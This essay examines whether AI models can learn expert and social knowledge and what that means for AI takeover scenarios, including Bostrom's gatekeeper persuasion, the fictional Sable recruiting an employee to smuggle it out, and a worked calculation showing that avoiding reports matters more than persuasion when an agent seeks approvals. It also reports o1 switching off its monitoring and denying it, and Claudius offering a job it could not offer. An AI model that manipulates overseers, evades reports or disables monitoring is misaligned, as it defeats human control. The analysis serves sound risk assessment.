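The main evidence that a model can pick up what experienced workers know comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 workers who answered customers' questions by text chat for a software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet.

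Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, with most of the gains going to beginners. In the 2023 working paper, novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the assistant had little effect on experienced and highly skilled ones. In the published version, the best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. People with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as people with more than six months' experience without it.

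The economists think the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. Its developers had trained it on past support conversations, including how each one turned out and who had handled it. Once newer workers had the assistant, their messages became more like those of skilled colleagues. They also kept some of their improvement when the system went down, so they had apparently learned from it and not only copied it.

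Part of the gain may have come from faster access to written facts, because the assistant could also point workers to the company's technical documents, and beginners benefit most from finding the official answer quickly. The overall figures do not separate this effect from the value of tacit knowledge. They also do not show that the skilled workers were unable to describe what they did, since they may never have been asked.

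Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared a model's account of how expert maths tutors work with one based on interviews. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 real tutoring exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write down how the experts think. Separately, they had GPT-4o write such a guide without seeing any exchanges.

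People with no experience of maths tutoring then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices fell short of the experts on average, so a negative number means the novices scored higher.

| Guide the novices read | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, from its training alone | 0.48 |
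| From interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the tutoring exchanges | −0.09 |

GPT-4o's knowledge of tutoring from its general training helped the novices about as much as what the experts could say about themselves. The exchanges provided a further benefit that neither of these did, but it disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit what it drew from the exchanges into three steps.

GPT-4o's guide had a clear advantage over the interview guide only for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide had tutors acknowledge the child's effort at the start and end with encouragement. The interview guide also included encouragement, but only as one of ten options. The point had therefore come up in the interviews, but the guide's format made it easy to overlook. GPT-4o also produced the scores. The experiment is decent evidence that examples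 of expert work contain teachable habits that an interview-based guide can miss, but weaker evidence that experts could not have put those habits into words.

A model can also collect knowledge by asking employees. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that documents a company database by questioning one employee after another, following up whenever somebody mentions a colleague who might know more. It recovered at least a mention of every column in 94.9% of 864 simulations, although in most of them it never spoke to the one employee who knew everything.

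Despite the title, the agent comes closer to solving Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge, where facts are spread over many people, than Polanyi's problem of tacit knowledge, where people know more than they can tell. The employees were themselves language models, and each had a written description of its knowledge. Real staff may be busy, wrong, or unwilling to explain what makes them indispensable.

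In the support and tutoring studies, the models learned from records of particular people at work, with some indication of whose work was good. Public text rarely contains such records. Zeng and colleagues show what they can cost with the example of a bankruptcy auction, where Google's winning bid for Spirit Airlines' internal data was $10 million. The data include staff emails, chat messages and calendars, and Google planned to use them partly for AI training. Even such an archive often leaves out what each person knew when they made a decision, and one bankrupt airline may have worked differently from other companies.

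These results also don't extend to collective tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks people acquire only by taking part in a group's life. A support conversation has a customer reporting a fault and an outcome the company can measure, whereas a manager's choice of when to raise a difficult subject usually has neither.

### Knowledge, access, memory and authority

Claudius sold stock below cost and gave unwise discounts, but neither failure looks like a gap in expert knowledge. Almost any language model can explain why a shop should charge more than it pays, and Claudius's results improved after Anthropic made several changes, including making the purchase price always visible. This suggests that Claudius sold below cost because it couldn't always see what the stock had cost. With the discounts, Claudius had the information and agreed that they made no sense, yet it went back to offering them.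 Better instructions later reduced the discounts without giving it any new information about its customers.

Limited memory is a plausible cause of other failures, but its effect is harder to isolate. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents and a shared store of plans and results. The four models that planned reliably at both levels eventually met 92–99% of their weekly goals and 82–93% of their monthly ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer chain of commitments agents must track over a month. The models were old and another model judged the results, but real employees also do better when they can remember the previous month. Agents in AutoBuddy-Bench start each day with an empty memory, so they can never learn from a colleague's annoyance that they keep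 reopening settled matters.

GPT-6.1 Sol often asked for permission it already had, while Claudius offered someone a job it had no power to offer. Giving agents more authority would help with the first problem but make the second more damaging. Even in the second phase, Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase.

The remaining knowledge concerns who has influence, who is joking and what a colleague will infer from a vague excuse. Some of this is general psychology that novels and advice columns cover at length, so a model that gets it wrong has probably not used what it learned. The rest is specific to each workplace. Claudius could not have known from its training which members of staff liked to play tricks, though after a month of their messages it had plenty of evidence.

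A direct test would be to give an agent a year of one office's messages and approvals, then have it predict which of next month's requests will stall and who will stall them. Researchers could compare its predictions with those of a recent recruit and of someone who has worked there for ten years. If the agent did no better than the recruit, even with access to every record, it would probably be missing the kind of knowledge people pick up from informal conversation at work.

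## What risk scenarios assume and what the evidence supports

Some accounts of AI catastrophe describe a future system that gets past its overseers, recruits helpers and wins over governments. These are much larger tasks than predicting which requests will stall in one office. Some of them would take deep knowledge of particular people, while others would take hardly any.

### What the scenarios grant

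Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which includes modelling people's psychology and persuading them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He suggests an AI could use social manipulation to recruit human supporters, talk the "gatekeepers" of an isolated computer into connecting it to the internet, or persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action.

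Bostrom argues that a system good enough at AI research could build whatever abilities it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. He does not claim that it would learn all of these from text. Research ability may be enough to develop general skill with people, but the system would still need inside information to learn who really makes the decisions in a particular ministry.

Bostrom also retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. The AI then needs someone to mix the vials that arrive, and it can use anyone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool. Bostrom notes that this step takes no more than human intelligence, because people fall for such tricks every day.

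In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. They speculate that an AI with a deep understanding of the brain might create "memory illusions", such as a firm memory of an instruction that a boss never gave. They add that "our argument doesn't require it", because an AI could simply pay people.

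One example offered as evidence is Truth Terminal, an account on X run by a language model. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and at the time of writing it had 250,000 followers and held cryptocurrency worth about $51 million on paper. The case shows that some people will give an AI money and attention because it amuses them, but it would be harder for an AI to hire someone for a job they recognise as dangerous.

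The book also describes Sable, a fictional AI whose developer, Galvanic, trained it on the personal writings of most of its employees. Sable can therefore identify which employee would feel most sorry for a mistreated AI, and what to say to get that person to smuggle it out instead of raising the alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that one of the company's AIs might be sentient. He published his conversations with it, and Google fired him.

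Sable never uses this plan. It finds a way to influence its own training while working on mathematics problems, and leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved because a proof would attract too much attention. Even this requires Sable to predict how the company will react, though that prediction is easy.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relies more on lasting relationships. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned system advises company leaders and government officials, who come to depend on it and give it increasing autonomy. Such a system would benefit from all five kinds of knowledge, but much of its influence would come from consistently giving useful advice, which would reduce its need for psychological tricks.

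| Step | Knowledge it needs most |
|---|---|
| Find somebody online to mix the vials | General psychology |
| Talk a gatekeeper into connecting the AI | A particular person, live interaction |
| Persuade a state or organisation | Published rules, unwritten practice, particular people |
| Pay followers to do small jobs | General psychology |
| Pick the employee who will smuggle the AI out | Particular people, live interaction |
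| Become a government's trusted adviser | All five kinds |

### The sceptics and the replies to them

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom treats great intelligence as if it brought "virtual omnipotence". Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might have as much power over us as humans have over mice, but it might also be more like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse and no great power over mice.

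The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit of which Soares is president, published a reply titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It argues that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent, and that an AI would need only the kind of advantage humans have over chimpanzees. Speed alone might provide that advantage, since a system that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

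Speed helps much less when the work depends on another person. If a finance director took one minute to answer a question, such a system would have nearly two years to think before he replied. It could go through everything he had written and rehearse every argument, but it would learn nothing new about him until he answered. MIRI accepts a similar limit in physics, where a discovery might have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator.

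Davis also argues that a master manipulator would have to understand what people consider moral, because an AI that came across as amoral would be at a great disadvantage. He infers that it should then be easy to make the AI follow human morality. MIRI answers that we can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them, as confidence tricksters do. But Davis is probably right that manipulation requires understanding human morality, and present models seem to understand it fairly well, judging by their scores on tests of how people ought to behave at work.

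In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski objects that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, an AI may be no more able to "think like a human" than we are to "think like a cat". He gives the example of Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. However much Hawking knew about cats, he could not persuade it to get in.

However, cats leave no written record of their thoughts, and Hawking could not reason with his cat in a language it understood. A language model starts with an enormous amount of evidence about people, and they can understand what it writes. The comparison is still fair in one respect, which is that someone can know a great deal about a person and fail to persuade them.

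Elsewhere in the talk, Ceglowski imagines visitors in robes who make an airtight case that a UFO is coming. Their host can't refute them but can still send them away, because everything else about them suggests a cult. Likewise, a gatekeeper who has decided never to connect the AI, whatever it says, doesn't have to win an argument with it.

More recent critics have focused on whether the plans would work. A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that persuasion experiments often ask people only to change an opinion, which does them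 no harm.

The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did involve a cost, but Claude's success there is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a small gift to charity hardly goes against anyone's interests. An employee who smuggled out her company's AI would risk her career and perhaps prison, and researchers could not ethically test that with real consequences.

Another complaint is that no result could count against the scenarios. A critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu is titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The Sable story is open to this complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways for Sable to steal a copy of itself or find computer chips, and write that one of them works and "it doesn't matter which". If experiments showed that no AI could pick out a sympathetic employee, they could point to another plan.

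They could also answer that the story only has to be possible. AI in Context, which made a video of the story, says in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book gives Sable several abilities that today's most powerful models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years. Besides learning from pretraining text, a future system could also learn by talking to people, searching and reading private records.

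Each of these sources would help fill different gaps. Conversations with millions of users could teach a system a lot about people in general, but not much about one director who never uses it. Searching finds public rules and facts. Private records could reveal local practice and individual habits, but an institution can decide who reads them, and a system would need hacking skill to break in before it could use its knowledge of people. A system might learn from all three sources, which is a good reason to prepare for one that does. But to estimate how likely a scenario is, we would also need the probability of each step.

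### Testing the assumption kind by kind

The table rates how well current evidence supports the claim that a model has expert knowledge of each kind.

| Kind of knowledge | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General psychology | Well supported | Models forecast the average results of unpublished experiments well |
| Particular people | Partly supported | A few supplied facts help, but predictions of individuals are weak |
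| Published rules | Well supported | Strong models apply most rules correctly once they have the right page |
| Unwritten local practice | Untested | Nobody appears to have tested predictions about how a real office works |
| Live interaction | Partly supported | Models persuade strangers well, but are uneven at finding out what people think |

None of these ratings puts a model close to Bostrom's standard of exceeding everyone else combined. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, which does not make it better than the whole field of psychology. The ratings also cover what models can do, regardless of how they learned to do it. For a risk scenario, it makes little difference whether a system learned about people from novels, human raters or recorded conversations.

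The rating for published rules is less certain for rules that are local or have changed recently. An AI could probably register a company in a large country. It would have more trouble with a small town's planning rules, though a human expert from elsewhere would also have to look those up.

The Sable story goes furthest beyond the evidence in what it assumes an AI can know about particular people. Suppose an AI ranks a company's 1,000 employees by how much sympathy it expects each to feel for it. Suppose also that its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with employees' actual sympathy, roughly the level that digital twins have reached, and that both follow a bell curve. The top-ranked employee will on average be only 0.65 standard deviations more sympathetic than the mean, ahead of about 74% of colleagues. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be about 2.6 standard deviations, ahead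 of more than 99%.

Sable has read these employees' personal writings, so its predictions could be much better than a digital twin's. A company could test this by giving a model the past messages of consenting staff and having it predict their answers to questions they had never discussed.

The evidence on live interaction is strongest where the model needs little information about its partner. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people in their policy experiments into 49 overlapping subgroups by age, politics, personality and other characteristics. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them. An approach that works on nearly every kind of person is more useful to a system that can choose whom to approach than to one whose success depends on a single person who has already refused.

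No one has tested whether models can work out an organisation's unwritten practices, largely because the test requires access to private records and to staff who will say how things really work. The customer-support study and Anthropic's shop provide only indirect evidence, since neither tested whether a model could identify, for example, which official quietly blocks proposals.

### One approval from fifty people, or from one

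Suppose an AI agent needs an institution to approve a large purchase of computing time. Any of 50 members of staff can approve it, and each would agree with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If the approval has to come from one named person, who also agrees with probability 0.05, the chance is 5%.

If the agent becomes twice as persuasive, each person agrees with probability 0.10. With 50 people to ask, the chance that at least one agrees rises from 92% to about 99.5%, which makes little practical difference. With one person to ask, the chance doubles from 5%, but only to 10%. Insight into individuals is therefore worth much more when the agent has only one person to ask.

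The 92% figure depends on people deciding independently, but colleagues talk to one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the security team has warned everyone about such requests. Nobody agrees if they have been warned, and each person has a 10% chance of agreeing if they haven't. Each person still agrees 5% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one approval falls to about 50%.

The agent's own requests can also set off a warning. Suppose each person agrees with probability 0.05, reports the request with probability 0.10, and otherwise ignores it. The agent asks one person at a time, and the first report ends the attempt. Its chance of getting an approval before anyone reports it is about

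0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.33.

The agent could write to all 50 people at once, before any warning spreads. There would still be a 92% chance that somebody agrees, but also a more than 99% chance that somebody reports the request, and the institution could then cancel the approval. The chance that at least one person agrees and nobody reports it is 0.90⁵⁰ − 0.85⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An agent that needs an approval to last, or needs nobody to notice it, therefore has much less than a 92% chance of success.

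Because of these warnings, knowing how to avoid a report can be more valuable than knowing how to persuade. In the one-at-a-time version, doubling the probability of agreement raises the chance of success from 33% to 50%. Cutting the probability of a report from 10% to 1% instead raises it to about 80%. To avoid reports, the agent has to know what an ordinary request looks like in that office, who normally sends it and through which channel, which are mostly matters of local practice. The careless hints in the Slack experiment suggest that current systems can misjudge what others will notice.

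To persuade the named approver, the agent would also need to know what she worries about, whose advice she trusts and what she has refused before, and it would have to adapt if she raised an unexpected objection. It could try again next month, but her decisions would not be independent, because she would probably remember why she had refused. If the rules also required a second signature from someone equally reluctant who decided independently, the chance of approval would fall from 5% to 0.25%. But if the second signatory signed whatever the first had signed, the chance would stay at 5%, and an agent that knew this could concentrate on persuading the first.

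The same calculation applies to a list of alternative plans. If Sable had ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success, at least one would work about 89% of the time. But several of its plans require that nobody at Galvanic notices, so one good monitoring system might defeat all of those plans. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate part of this by imagining that Galvanic catches Sable and stops, while a competitor with weaker safeguards carries on. Whether that second attempt counts as independent depends on whether the companies tell each other what they found and whether the competitor listens.

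### Extrapolating in both directions

Although AI has beaten champion debaters, the experiments give little support to the idea that a more advanced system could persuade anyone of anything. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length, and most of its effect on opinions was gone within a year. If the trend across the 19 models in the *Levers* experiments continued, a thousandfold increase in computing power for pretraining would add about five points of persuasion. That could decide a close referendum, but most people's views would change little.

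The trend may not continue. A system that practised on millions of real conversations and learned from the results might improve much faster than one that only had more pretraining. But there are also limits to improvement, because a person's decision may depend on something they haven't thought about yet.

Present failures are an equally poor guide to permanent limits. The scenario with the vials, which Yudkowsky sketched in 2006, required an AI to predict how proteins fold. He and Soares recall that sceptics at the time called this pure fantasy, or expected it to take even a superintelligence months of gradual work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which were far from superintelligent, solved most of the problem between 2018 and 2022.

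AlphaFold's success is a good reason not to treat a hard problem as impossible. But its developers had a large public database of protein structures to train on, and could check each prediction against a measured structure. No such database exists for why managers approve requests. The closest thing is a set of recorded conversations that researchers used to train a predictor of persuasive replies. More and better records could well produce larger gains than that predictor did, so it matters a lot who collects them.

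Weak results on written tests can mislead too. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tested open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI on stories about what people know and believe, including some in which a character hides an inconvenient truth. Reading comprehension had improved across the models, but accuracy fell as the questions about minds became harder, and post-training tended to lower accuracy on the hardest ones. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of these models can yet reason well enough to scheme against its developers or users.

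The conclusion is too strong. Aoshima and Akiyama themselves describe tests in which the evaluation group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a task that conflicted with its monitoring. In some runs the model switched the monitoring off and later denied knowing about it. A flat denial takes little understanding of the listener, so a model could fail the hard stories and still deceive someone, especially someone with no other way to check.

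### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

Several developers publish safety frameworks in which they list dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them and commit to precautions if a model reaches a threshold. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. A model would reach the "high" level if its content were as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories and said it would address the risk in other ways, including its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

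The persuasiveness AI has shown so far is far below the old critical level. Even in the policy experiments, where people had nothing to lose by agreeing, AI persuaded fewer than half of those who had started out opposed. It is impossible to say whether AI would now reach the old high level, because nobody has defined how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is. OpenAI could have replaced that wording with a measurable standard, such as outperforming professional persuaders when people have something to lose.

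Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Separate thresholds address the risk of a model evading human control, based on its ability to reason about how to do so. An AI that manipulated its own overseers, as in Bostrom's gatekeeper example, would therefore not clearly fall under the manipulation threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues warn specifically that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people who audit it.

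Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2024 policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the ability too poorly understood. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign its safety chapter. The code's description of this risk covers manipulation of both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

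An experiment with thousands of strangers can measure how far a model shifts opinion across a population. To learn whether it could influence a decision-maker, researchers would have to recruit people who know the subject and expect manipulation, give the model weeks of contact and realistic background records, and let colleagues compare notes. Aoshima and Akiyama propose that developers add theory-of-mind tests to their safety evaluations. Such tests could help explain why a model succeeded with a decision-maker, but a low score would not rule out success by other means, such as a large payment.
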